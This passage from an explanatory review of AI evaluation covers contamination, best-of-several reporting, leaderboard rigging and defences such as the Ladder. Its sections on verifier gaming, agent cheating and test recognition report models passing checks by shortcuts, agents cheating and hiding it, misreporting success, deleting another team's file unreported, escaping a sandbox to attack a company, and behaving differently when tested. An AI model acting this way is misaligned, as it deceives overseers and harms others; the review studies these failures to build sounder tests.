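Adding axes recovers some of this detail but makes the result less stable. *A Four Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* fits four abilities and places groups of people on the same scales. On its "fluid intelligence" axis, models have probably passed the average person but not human experts. Four of its ten runs settled on a different solution, where the predicted dates for overtaking the top groups differ by months to years.

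### Profiles of abilities

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power*, define the axes before they look at any model's scores. They wrote rubrics for 18 kinds of demand, each on a scale from 0 to 5 or more. Eleven concern general capabilities, such as logical reasoning, and five concern areas of knowledge. The other two rate how unusual an item is and how long it takes. A system's profile comes from four steps:

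1. A language model, GPT-4o, rates every test item on all 18 scales.
2. The system answers the items.
3. For each scale and level, the researchers keep only items on which no other demand is higher.
4. They fit a falling curve to the success rate at each level. The system's ability is the level at which it succeeds half the time.

Llama-3.1-405B had an ability of 4.3 in natural-science knowledge and answered 62% of that scale's items correctly. According to a 2025 preprint, adding hundreds of copies of the hardest items would lower its accuracy below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each difficulty level would not change.

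Profiles can explain scores that seem to conflict. A small DeepSeek model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on the easier half of OlymMATH, 59.1% on GPQA and 13.3% on the harder half of OlymMATH, although their creators present all four as tests of reasoning. The model's abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2. A typical GSM8K item demands levels 2, 1 and 0 in those abilities, while the hard OlymMATH items demand about 4 and sometimes 5. GPQA demands less reasoning than the easy OlymMATH items but much more scientific knowledge.

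Unlike average accuracy, the ratings also help predict which items a system will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each of 15 language models, using the 18 ratings and a measure of how hard the answer is to guess. The area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for random guessing, was 0.84 on items from familiar tasks, 0.81 on new tasks and 0.75 on new benchmarks. A language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question text did equally well on familiar tasks but worse on new ones.

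A profile takes much more work to produce than an index. The researchers needed 289,944 ratings for 16,108 items, and checked a sample against the consensus of five people. Agreement was high, but the test covers only text and has few items on some abilities, such as about 300 on understanding other minds.

The abilities of strong systems are also hard to measure. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, got 84% of all the items right, and some ability estimates are above level 5, where there are few items. To stabilize the curves, the fitting procedure adds an artificial point with zero success at level 20 and gives it half the total weight. High ability estimates therefore depend partly on that choice, and measuring current models would require harder items. Users also still have to decide which abilities matter, since a profile does not rank systems by itself.

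### How the averaging rule picks the winner

Suppose an insurer compares three systems that send customers' letters to the right department. It measures their accuracy on ordinary letters, letters from new offices, handwritten letters (the worst group for all three systems), and a new set of categories after each system has seen five examples per category.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
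| Ordinary letters | 90% | 78% | 92% |
| New offices | 80% | 74% | 82% |
| Handwritten letters | 60% | 70% | 72% |
| New categories | 86% | 72% | 42% |
| Average score | **79%** | 73.5% | 72% |
| Worst score | 60% | **70%** | 42% |
| Average rank (1 is best) | 2.0 | 2.5 | **1.5** |

A has the highest average mainly because scores vary most on new categories, which gives that row the most influence. B has the highest worst score because it has no severe weakness. C has the best average rank because it comes first three times, but each time by only 2 points. With 1,000 letters per test and a separate sample for each system, a 2-point gap could easily be due to chance.

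A system's average rank also depends on which other systems are compared. Adding three poor systems that beat C only on new categories would worsen C's average rank to 2.25 and put A in the lead, even though A's and C's scores would stay the same.

The insurer should choose the rule based on its needs, before it sees the results. If it often adds categories, C is a bad choice however it ranks. If it must serve every customer acceptably, the worst score matters more than the average.

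Researchers face the same choice when they average over datasets. In Wenzel and colleagues' study, 90 of the 172 dataset pairs came from a single task with computer-generated pictures of car interiors. A plain average would have given that task more than half the weight, so Wenzel and colleagues weighted all ten tasks equally.

### What a usable report contains

The insurer needs the separate scores and enough detail to interpret them, whichever rule it uses. A report on system A might contain the following.

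| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim | At offices absent from the training data, the system sends at least 75% of letters to the right department |
| Score and margin | 80% ± 2.5 points, from 1,000 letters with one run each |
| Weakest group | 60% ± 6.8 points, from 200 handwritten letters, a group named before the test |
| Conditions | Typed and handwritten letters in English from 200 new offices, five per office |
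| Harness | Model version, full prompt, reasoning effort, tools, no memory between letters, no retries |
| Not tested | Letters written to mislead the system |

If letters from the same office tend to succeed or fail together, like the questions about one passage in DROP, these margins are too narrow and the 80% may not support the claim.

The report should describe the harness because, as Ho and colleagues note, tests often use different settings from real products. If the insurer plans to run the system with a shorter prompt or a lower reasoning effort, it should repeat the test with those settings.

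## How scores rise without the ability

A report can state its claim, margin and conditions correctly and still mislead, because a score can rise without a matching rise in the ability it is meant to measure. Such a rise counts as gaming even if nobody intended it. A developer may cause one accidentally by training a model on web pages, and a researcher may do the same by trying forty designs and publishing the best.

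### Test items in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data. A model that has read a question together with its answer may repeat the answer without working it out. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) trained small language models, with 34 to 344 million parameters, on text that contained between 0 and 3,162 copies of the test problems from MATH, a mathematics benchmark. Scores rose with the number of copies, most sharply at around 100, and the same number of copies raised scores more in larger models.

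Outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, but they can write a new test to the same specification as the original and see whether the model's score falls. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. Their new test, GSM1k, has 1,205 problems that people wrote without help from AI.

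A twin of a test set is informative only if it is as hard as the original. Zhang and colleagues matched their new problems to GSM8K's in the number of solution steps and the size of the answers, then checked the match in three ways. In 15 minutes, people solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones. Other people tried to pick the one new problem out of five and succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Two language models that predate GSM8K's publication also scored about the same on both sets.

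The leading models of 2024 showed little or no drop on the test built to match GSM8K. Others, especially in the Phi and Mistral families, scored up to 8% lower. Models with larger drops tended to assign a higher probability to the text of the GSM8K test problems, which suggests they had partly memorised those problems.

If a model's accuracy doesn't drop on new problems, that does not prove its training data were clean. Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. Zhang and colleagues think it more likely that a strong enough model learns to solve such problems even if the test was in its training data. A drop doesn't prove that the ability is missing either. Phi-2 lost 6% but still solved more than half of the new problems.

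Recitation is a more direct sign of contamination. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) tested four public base models, which are trained to continue text and have had little or no further training as assistants. The study gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let the model keep writing after its answer. The study counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out both the complete question and the reference answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 96.3% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, and reproduced a typo from one of them, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base recited 9.1% of the set.

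The study then recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks, marking every recited item wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first to last of the four, while DeepSeek's fell by only 1.5 points. This correction underestimates ability, because a model might have solved some of the recited items even if it had never seen them. On GSM8K, ERNIE recited 80.1% of the problems, and the correction lowered its score from 91.2% to 17.2%. It therefore solved about 92% of the problems it recited and 86% of the rest.

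ERNIE therefore probably either could solve most of the problems anyway or had memorised many that it did not recite. The second explanation is plausible because the matching rule is strict. HumanEval+ reuses the HumanEval problems, but ERNIE recited only 6.1% of it, probably because the reference solutions are written differently.

Scoring rules can leak, just as test questions can. Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks for agents, uses hidden tests to check the agent's work. In one task, the agent must write a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions for this task, Kimi K3.1 Pro gave the permitted range of all four voices, which appears only in the hidden tests. A model trained on music could guess those ranges, so a comparison with its predecessor, Kimi K3, provides stronger evidence. During normal work, Kimi K3.1 Pro stated apparent hidden rules on 9 of 63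 tasks, while Kimi K3 did so on 1. Schaeffer and Räuker, who first reported the behaviour, also edited a task so that it contradicted a hidden rule. The model kept following the hidden rule, although it should have followed the new instruction if it was only making sensible guesses.

### Tuning to a public test

A system can become fitted to a test without being trained on it. Each time developers keep a change because it raised the test score, the design takes in a little information about the test. That information may concern the particular test items or the narrow conditions they all share.

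Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, separated these two effects in tests of simulated robot arms. They used LIBERO, a benchmark on which 79 papers reported results in March 2026 alone, and drew new starting positions from its own generator. The success rates of three systems changed by less than a percentage point, so the systems had hardly adapted to the particular items. The rebuilt ImageNet test set had led to a similar conclusion for image classifiers.

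The shared conditions mattered much more. In CALVIN, another of the benchmarks, a robot attempts chains of five tasks, and its score is the average number it completes. The blocks on the table start in many different places during training, but always in the same places in the official test. When Jiang and colleagues moved the blocks to other positions within the training range, one system's score fell from 4.17 tasks to 3.14, and two older systems lost 0.75 and 0.50. New task sequences with the blocks in their usual places changed these scores by at most 0.11. Some of the new positions may be harder, but that would not readily explain why newer systems lost more than older ones.

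The evidence for coding agents is similar but weaker. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated a test by Lo and Lo, who had changed the requirements or the starting code of 89 familiar programming tasks. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Developers may have tuned the models to the original tasks, but scores would also fall if the changes had made the tasks harder. Comparing how people do on both versions, as was done for GSM1k, would help settle this.

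### Publishing the best of several scores

A published score can be too high even if nobody has tuned anything. Suppose a developer trains 20 equally good variants of a model and publishes only the highest test score. Suppose also that the scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the published score would be about 2.8 points too high on average.

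| Variants tested | Average excess of the best score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 points |
| 5 | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 2.3 points |
| 20 | 2.8 points |
| 50 | 3.4 points |

This excess would disappear on a fresh test. If the variants differ in quality, part of the winner's lead is real. When real differences and chance contribute equally to the variance in scores, the highest-scoring of the 20 variants is on average 1.4 points better than a typical one, and its score overstates its quality by another 1.4 points.

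This distinction was central to a dispute about Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard for language models. Visitors to the site type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model then turns the votes into a score for each model. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that the site let some companies test many variants privately and publish the score of only one. They counted 27 private variants from Meta leading up to the release of Llama 4.

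Singh and colleagues tried to estimate the advantage with a simulation, but the paper's two figures, about 100 points for 10 variants and about 50 for 20, are inconsistent. They also entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, as the paper discloses.

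LMArena, which runs the site, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It pointed out that the simulated gain depended on a variance the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Its own simulation gave a gain of around 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, and this gain shrinks as new votes arrive. On the usual scale for such ratings, a model with an 11-point lead wins about 51.6% of its comparisons. The two identical copies' scores each had a margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap between them is unsurprising. LMArena also said that its rules on private testing had been public since March 2024 and applied to every company.

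As the operators say, the part of the gain due to chance fades with fresh votes, but its initial size depends on how many votes each variant receives before the company chooses one. With a margin of error of 20 points, or a standard error of about 10, the best of 27 identical variants would start with a score about 20 points too high.

Their defence is less convincing where the variants really differ. In *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note, the operators argue that helping a company find its best model is part of a benchmark's job. But a variant that is no more capable can win more votes because voters like its style, and fresh votes would not correct this. Willison (2025) quotes the site's statement that Meta's Llama 4 entry was a version customised for human preference. The site then had to add the publicly released version separately. Willison also complains that the operators' first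 reply did not address the scores that companies could leave unpublished.

Readers can rarely tell from one score that a developer selected it from many. Warning signs include a score that falls as new data arrive, a tested version that differs from the released one, and a long run of records. According to Jiang and colleagues, new papers on robot control almost always claim the best result on every benchmark they report, because researchers choose the benchmarks and tune their systems for them. On LIBERO, only 19.8% of the claimed records had a large enough margin for the published averages to prove a statistically significant improvement. Many of the others may be real improvements, but readers cannot tell from the averages.

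### Satisfying the scorer without doing the task

Many language models now learn by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a task, a program called a verifier checks the result and rewards it if it passes, and training makes the rewarded behaviour more common. If the verifier accepts some answers that don't do the task, training can make those answers more common too.

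*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse and colleagues, 2026) studies this with 1,000 logic puzzles. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars and gives each train's direction, east or west. The task is to find a general rule that separates the two groups, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The ordinary verifier checks only whether the answer gives every listed train the right direction, so an answer that names each eastbound train passes even though it contains no general rule.

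To detect such answers, the researchers checked every answer a second time after renaming all the trains and cars but leaving their colours and other features unchanged. A rule about red cars still works, but a list of the old names fails. This is an invariance test like those in CheckList, applied to the answer instead of the question. An answer counts as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second. The table covers the 250 hardest puzzles. Its last column adds the first two to give the score a tester would see using only the ordinary verifier.

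| Model | Solved with a general rule | Passed by a shortcut | Score from the ordinary verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50% | 0.4% | 50% |
| GPT-5 mini, high reasoning effort | 44% | 24% | 68% |
| GPT-5 mini, low reasoning effort | 8% | 0% | 8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 3% | 74% | 77% |

GPT-5 nano would rank first under the ordinary verifier, although it found a general rule for only 3% of the puzzles. With more reasoning effort, GPT-5 mini found more rules and more shortcuts.

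Helff and colleagues attribute the shortcuts to training against verifiers, since none of the eight models without such training produced any. This comparison alone is not conclusive, because the researchers had to presume how OpenAI trained its models, and two of the three open OLMo models trained against verifiers produced no shortcuts.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence. The researchers trained two copies of a model with 7 billion parameters, one with the ordinary verifier and one with a verifier that renamed the trains. In the run with the ordinary verifier, the reward kept rising after about 250 steps, but the reward the same answers would have earned under the renaming check levelled off. By step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points on a scale with a maximum of 10. In the run with the renaming verifier, the gap stayed close to zero. The experiment shows that a lax verifier can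 cause this behaviour, but it included only one run for each verifier, on one kind of puzzle, so it gives little evidence of how often this happens in larger models.

### When the robustness test becomes the target

The renaming test also has a gap, because it leaves the trains' features unchanged. An answer could list each eastbound train by its full set of colours, lengths and loads instead of its name. This would still be a list of individual trains, but it would pass under any renaming, so a verifier that checked only for renaming would reward it as much as a real rule.

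If developers train on the changes in any fixed robustness suite, or choose designs by their scores on it, a high score may show only that they prepared for those particular changes. The guidelines for ImageNet-C discourage training on its corruptions for this reason.

Jiang and colleagues demonstrated the problem on SimplerEnv, a simulated test for robot systems that usually learn from recordings of real robots. Because simulation and reality look different, researchers read a high score as evidence that a system can generalise from real recordings to simulation. But the rules don't restrict the training data. X-VLA, a system with 900 million parameters and broad training, had succeeded in 92 of 96 attempts. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate network with only 22 million parameters for each task, using 120 demonstrations recorded in simulation under conditions very close to those of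 the official test. Together these networks succeeded in 91 of 96 attempts without having to generalise from real recordings. Researchers therefore can't tell from the score alone whether a system was trained this way, though the result is not evidence that X-VLA was.

The LIBERO benchmark is supposed to require systems to understand written instructions. Jiang and colleagues gave a small network a number in place of each instruction. The network scored between 98.8% and 100% on three of the four parts, within a percentage point of the best published results. Since the instructions come from a fixed public list, a system can score well without understanding any of them.

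### How often agents cheat

Agents can also game a test while taking it, for example by finding the answers online or tampering with the scoring software. Researchers call this cheating or reward hacking. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* that the UK's AI Security Institute had found that all five models it tested on cybersecurity tasks cheated, and that most did not admit it when asked.

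Cheating can account for much of a score. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) describes an audit of 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. Under the normal prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average, but 37.1% of those passes involved cheating, so they solved 26.1% of the tasks honestly.

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat on ordinary work. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives figures for models across the range.

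| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The difference between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance, but the order near the top is less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also counts actions that cross a boundary without fooling any scorer, so a model's cheating rate doesn't measure how much its benchmark scores are inflated. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a file that another team was using and finished without reporting it.

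The rates also depend on how much opportunity the scenarios offer. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of them. That study covered different models and a narrower kind of behaviour, so the figures are not directly comparable. NIST searched for cheating in its own records of agent tests and warns that its counts are not absolute rates, because its tool may have missed cases.

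In an extreme case in July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity benchmark escaped their isolated test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents exchanged messages as they looked for ways to deceive the benchmark's scorer.

### Systems that recognise tests

Some models show signs of recognising that they are in a test, for example by mentioning it in their written reasoning. This matters if it changes their behaviour. Suppose an agent recognises 80% of test scenarios and never cheats in those, but cheats in 4% of all other runs. Its measured rate would be 0.8% (20% of 4%), while its rate in real use would be 4%. An agent that cheats in 0.8% of runs everywhere would get the same score. Gray Swan's figure of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra does not show which case fits that model better.

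An agent whose good behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested has learned a shortcut, like a classifier that identifies cows by the grass behind them. Held-out data, shifted test sets and stress tests cannot expose this shortcut if every item still looks like a test.

Recognising a test can bias a model's results in either direction. The model might behave better than it would at work, or it might treat the test as a game and cheat more. It might also perform below its ability, so the test would understate its skill. The model's written reasoning is only a partial guide, since it can recognise a test without mentioning it, or mention one without acting differently.

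## Designing measures that are harder to game

A test builder can block particular ways of raising a score without the ability, but a general argument suggests that no fixed measure can block them all. It has three premises:

1. A measure samples only finitely many of a system's behaviours.
2. Some systems behave as intended on that sample and differently elsewhere.
3. Optimising for the score does not favour the system that has the intended ability.

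If all three are true, a developer who works hard enough on the score may end up with a system that lacks the ability.

Chollet gives the example of a hash table that stores situations together with the right action for each. In a new situation, it copies the action stored for the most similar old one. This program barely generalises, yet it can master any video game for which its developer can generate unlimited practice. OpenAI Five came close to this in practice. It trained on 45,000 years of play and beat top players of Dota 2, but within days of the public being able to play against it, people who were not champions found ways to beat it reliably.

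Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, prove a version of the argument for AI agents. An agent divides a fixed amount of effort among several qualities of its work, and the evaluation covers only some of them. If w is how much the user values a quality and r is how much the evaluation rewards it, the agent acts as if the quality had this weight:

measured quality: λr + (1 − λ)w

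unmeasured quality: (1 − λ)w

The parameter λ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the evaluation drives the agent's behaviour. Suppose two qualities matter equally to the user, only one is measured, and each grows with the square root of the effort spent on it. If λ = 0.5 leads the agent to give the measured quality twice the weight of the other, it puts 80% of its effort into the measured quality, although an even split would serve the user best.

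### How well the premises hold

The first premise is true of nearly every test. The exceptions are mathematical proofs that cover every allowed input and tests with so few possible inputs that the tester can try them all, such as the 49 shifted versions of a picture. Even these give no information about inputs outside the stated set.

When developers know the test items, a program can store the answers and guess everywhere else. Testing on a secret random sample makes this harder. If a system was finished before the sample was drawn and gets all 10,000 items right, its error rate on the population they were drawn from is below 0.03%, with 95% confidence. It can still fail on rare items or on items from another population.

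A measure doesn't have to rule out every shortcut, as long as the shortcuts are harder to build than the ability it tests. Two systems with the same score can still differ in the resources they need. For example, a program could multiply three-digit numbers by looking up each product in a table of 810,000 entries. For ten-digit numbers, the table would need about 8 × 10¹⁹ entries, and any developer would find it easier to program multiplication.

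This reply works only for shortcuts the test builder has thought of, since nobody can estimate how hard an unknown one is to exploit. Wang and Huang's proof doesn't refute it, because they assume that λ is above zero. An agent with λ = 0 would neglect nothing, and whether training produces such an agent is an empirical question. Wang and Huang suggest estimating λ by comparing an agent's behaviour with and without evaluation. They also argue that evaluation must fall behind as agents gain tools, because 10 tools form 45 pairs and 100 tools form 4,950, and each pair can go wrong in its own way. But many of those pairs may matter little, and one test of a complete task can exercise several at once.

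*Fixed-Point Theorems and the Ethics of Radical Transparency* (2025) uses a theorem about computer programs to argue that, for any fully published automatic audit, some program passes while violating the audit's purpose. The theorem does not show that training would find such a program. Adding randomness or undisclosed criteria to the audit would make the program harder to construct.

Ho and colleagues found little sign of gaming when they estimated each model's capability twice, once from benchmarks that developers might have optimised for and once from the others. The two estimates differed little more than they did when the benchmarks were split at random. This method would miss gaming that raised all scores alike, and because it averages over many benchmarks, it could also miss heavy contamination of a few.

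### Private test sets and the Ladder

A private test set stops developers from training on its items. Kaggle, a company that hosts prediction contests, publishes the test inputs but withholds the correct labels. During a contest it scores submissions on one part of the test set, and it uses the other part for the final ranking. Withholding the labels also prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Even when the test items are secret, as with ARC-AGI's hidden puzzles, developers can still train on items of the same kind.

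Another limit is that every published score reveals something about the hidden labels. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that needs no knowledge of the task. Someone submits 1,000 lists of random yes-or-no answers, keeps the 500 or so that score above 50%, and takes the majority answer for each item. The vote combines the lists' small advantages over chance. With 4,000 hidden labels, the combined list should score about 61%, but only 50% on fresh items.

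The Ladder mechanism makes a leaderboard harder to game by limiting the feedback participants get. It shows a participant a new score only if the submission beats the last score shown by more than a set step, such as one percentage point, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of that step. Otherwise it repeats the old score.

| Submission | Accuracy on the hidden labels | Needed for a new score | Score shown |
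|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.3% | any | 70% |
| 2 | 70.9% | above 71% | 70% |
| 3 | 71.2% | above 71% | 71% |
| 4 | 70.4% | above 72% | 71% |
| 5 | 73.6% | above 72% | 74% |
| 6 | 74.8% | above 75% | 74% |

An ordinary leaderboard would have shown the second submission beating the first by 0.6 points. With 4,000 labels, a score near 70% has a standard error of 0.7 points, so a participant who builds on that difference may be fitting noise. The Ladder lets the displayed score rise only about a hundred times, however many submissions the participant makes.

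With k submissions and n hidden labels, the random-list attack can inflate a score on an ordinary leaderboard by an amount that grows with √(k/n). The Ladder's error is at most on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3). With 4,000 labels, going from 100 to 10,000 submissions multiplies the ordinary leaderboard's inflation by 10 and the Ladder's error bound by about 1.1.

Blum and Hardt also rescored 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle contest with a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size, and the rankings hardly changed. Because that contest had little overfitting, the result shows that the Ladder does little harm to a contest that isn't being gamed. The evidence that it resists score inflation comes from the proof and a simulated attack.

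In exchange for this protection, participants don't see small real improvements until they add up to a full step. The protection also weakens if one participant opens several accounts. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the amount of test data needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Blum and Hardt suggest a stricter version that runs one Ladder for each place in the ranking instead of one for each participant.

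A company can game a leaderboard based on votes by entering many variants of a model, since one may get a lucky score. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026) proposes that each company rank its own models, and that no model score higher than one its maker ranked above it. The company then gains nothing from a lucky score for a weak variant. But an unlucky score for its best model also caps the scores of its other models, so a company that mainly wants to win a separate table for open models may do better by misreporting its ranking. Cohere recommends a simpler rule that forbids companies from withdrawing scores after submission.

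### Renewed and generated items

Continually replacing test items before developers can learn them makes a benchmark harder to game. However, someone has to keep writing new items, and scores from different editions are comparable only if some systems are tested on both.

Replacing test items fails to prevent gaming when the new items closely resemble the old. Chatbot Arena, which Singh and colleagues describe as a live benchmark, constantly receives new requests from its visitors. Yet Cohere reports that models trained on a larger share of past Arena data had win rates 20% to 30% higher. Some of that gain may be real skill at answering what visitors ask, but it gives little reason to expect a similar gain on other tasks.

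A program can also generate new items for every test, which makes memorised answers useless, but some of those items may be flawed. In *BenchBench* (2026), language models designed benchmarks for other models. Designers that produced more flawed items also tended to produce items that separated strong models from weak ones less well (a correlation of −0.62). Many of the benchmarks looked hard because their questions were invalid or ambiguous. Models that answered questions well were not necessarily good at writing them (a correlation of about 0.37).

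If the program that generates a test's items is public, developers can use it for unlimited practice. Chollet makes this objection to CoinRun and Obstacle Tower, which test game-playing systems on levels they haven't seen. Anyone can generate more levels, so even a hash table that only looks up stored answers could do well with enough storage. Hiding the generator helps, but its items may still share a pattern that developers can infer from a few examples.

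### Baselines that should fail

A test builder can look for shortcuts by removing the part of the input that the task is supposed to require. If a system still scores well, the test doesn't measure whether the system uses that part. Jiang and colleagues cite an early test of questions about pictures. Answering "yes" to every question that began "Do you see a" was right 87% of the time, so a system could score well on those questions without the picture or the rest of the question. The test's makers then paired each question with similar pictures for which the answers differed.

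The small network that had done well on LIBERO without reading any instructions did worse when Jiang and colleagues tested it on other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Network without instructions | Best published result |
|---|---|---|
| CALVIN, new table scene (tasks completed out of 5) | 3.24 | 4.78 |
| RoboTwin 2.0, standard scenes | 60.4% | 95.8% |
| RoboCasa | 18.8% | 79.2% |

These lower scores do not prove that RoboTwin 2.0 and RoboCasa require understanding of language. The network was also much smaller than its competitors and had no large-scale training on robot data, and either could explain the gap. A baseline's failure rules out only one shortcut, but training one is still worthwhile because it takes little compute and would expose a flaw in the test if it succeeded.

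For agents, the simplest baseline is to submit nothing. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) describes an agent that was asked to summarise a chapter but stopped after reading the file, and received full marks for an empty submission. Scoring an empty submission before testing any agents would have revealed the fault.

The same paper describes a case that such a baseline would miss. The agent had to write a program for Core War, a game in which small programs try to disable each other inside a simulated computer. The test ran 100 rounds against a single opponent and kept the program's memory between rounds. The agent wrote a program that tried two stock strategies, then used whichever won more often for the remaining rounds. Changing the opponents and clearing the memory between rounds would remove this advantage.

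### How hard it is to rig a leaderboard

Many leaderboards combine scores from dozens of datasets, and a developer may be able to reach the top by training on only some of them. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats such a leaderboard as an election in which each dataset is a voter that ranks the models. Training a model on a dataset then corresponds to bribing a voter to put that model first.

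For two leaderboards, researchers calculated how many datasets each model would have to train on to rank first, assuming that training gives a perfect score on the chosen datasets and changes nothing else. One leaderboard had 22 models on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. The other had 4,507 models on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The table gives the median number of datasets over all models.

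| Ranking rule | What decides a model's place | MMLU | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | Its average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) |
| Median | Its middle score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) |
| Pairwise majority | Whether it matches or beats each rival on at least half the datasets | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) |
| Mean win rate | The share of models it matches or beats, averaged over datasets | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) |

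A mean score is easy to game because one large gain can make up for many small deficits. Suppose a model trails the leader by 5 points on average over ten datasets. Raising its score on one of them from 40% to 100% adds 6 points to its average and puts it ahead. Under mean win rate, the same gain raises the model's score only according to how many rivals it overtakes on that dataset.

A typical model is far from the top, so the serious risk comes from models that are already close. On MMLU, three of the 22 models (14%) could lead after training on at most five subjects when ranked by the mean, compared with one (5%) when ranked by pairwise majority or mean win rate. That one is the existing leader, which needs no training, so no challenger could take the lead under either of those two rules by training on five subjects or fewer.

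Gordienko and colleagues also prove that finding the smallest set of datasets to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate and under Borda count, which awards points for each place and gives the same ranking as mean win rate when there are no ties. This offers limited protection, because NP-hardness concerns the worst case among all possible leaderboards. BIG-Bench Hard has only about 17 million possible sets of tasks, few enough for a computer to check one by one. The researchers used standard software to find the exact minimum for every model on both leaderboards. A developer doesn't need the minimum, because training on all 24 tasks would also work.

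Win rate is the hardest rule to rig by training, but like average rank, it depends on which other models are in the table. Stanford's HELM leaderboard switched from win rates to mean scores in 2025 partly for this reason. *Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) found that in a ranking based on head-to-head votes, adding ten copies of one well-chosen model moved another from 19th place to 4th, though most models gained between one and seven places. Pairwise majority avoids this problem when comparing two models, but it can produce a cycle in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.

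### Benchmarking as a game

Whether developers train for a test depends on what they gain from it. *Leaderboard Incentives* (Chen, Zhang and Hardt, 2026) models this as a game. A benchmark designer first sets the rules. Each developer has a model of some underlying quality and then decides how much to spend on training it for that benchmark. A developer's payoff is the reward for the model's rank minus the cost of this training.

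Suppose first place is worth 10 units more than second, and the developer in second place can overtake for 2. It does, and the former leader responds by spending a little more. This continues until another round would cost one of them more than the 10 units it would gain. That developer stops spending, so the other can spend less too, and overtaking becomes cheap again. There is no Nash equilibrium, a state in which no developer can gain by changing only its own choice.

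Chen and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists only if, for every pair of neighbours in the ranking, overtaking takes at least as much effort as it is worth. In that case nobody trains for the benchmark, and the ranking follows underlying quality. This result makes precise the reply that shortcuts need only take more effort than they are worth.

To make a measure harder to game, the designer can use tune-before-test, which trains every model on the same task data before scoring it. Further training then improves scores less. Chen and colleagues tried this with five Qwen2.5 models of different sizes on Winogrande, which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to. Without the common training, 18 extra steps were enough to change the ranking. After every model had trained for 3,000 steps, changing the ranking would have taken at least 384,668 extra steps.

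The researchers extrapolated the larger figure by fitting curves to 3,000 training steps and extending them to more than a hundred times that length. The models came from one family, where the larger ones are better throughout, and the theory assumes that a weaker model can't catch up more easily as scores rise. A small model that has memorised the test items breaks this assumption, because it can score 100% whatever its quality. Tune-before-test therefore protects against practice on the task but not against contamination. It also requires access to the model's weights, and it measures how good a model is after preparation, which may not be what a user wants to know.

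*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) models competition in which companies can also spend effort on influencing the benchmark itself, so that items they do well on count for more. Their incentive to do this grows with the stakes, and no rule about training removes it. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) models developers who can invest in several capabilities instead of one. In its data, some developers keep distinct strengths while the top scores move closer together. A ranking by a single underlying quality doesn't capture this pattern.

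### Searching for altered versions of a benchmark

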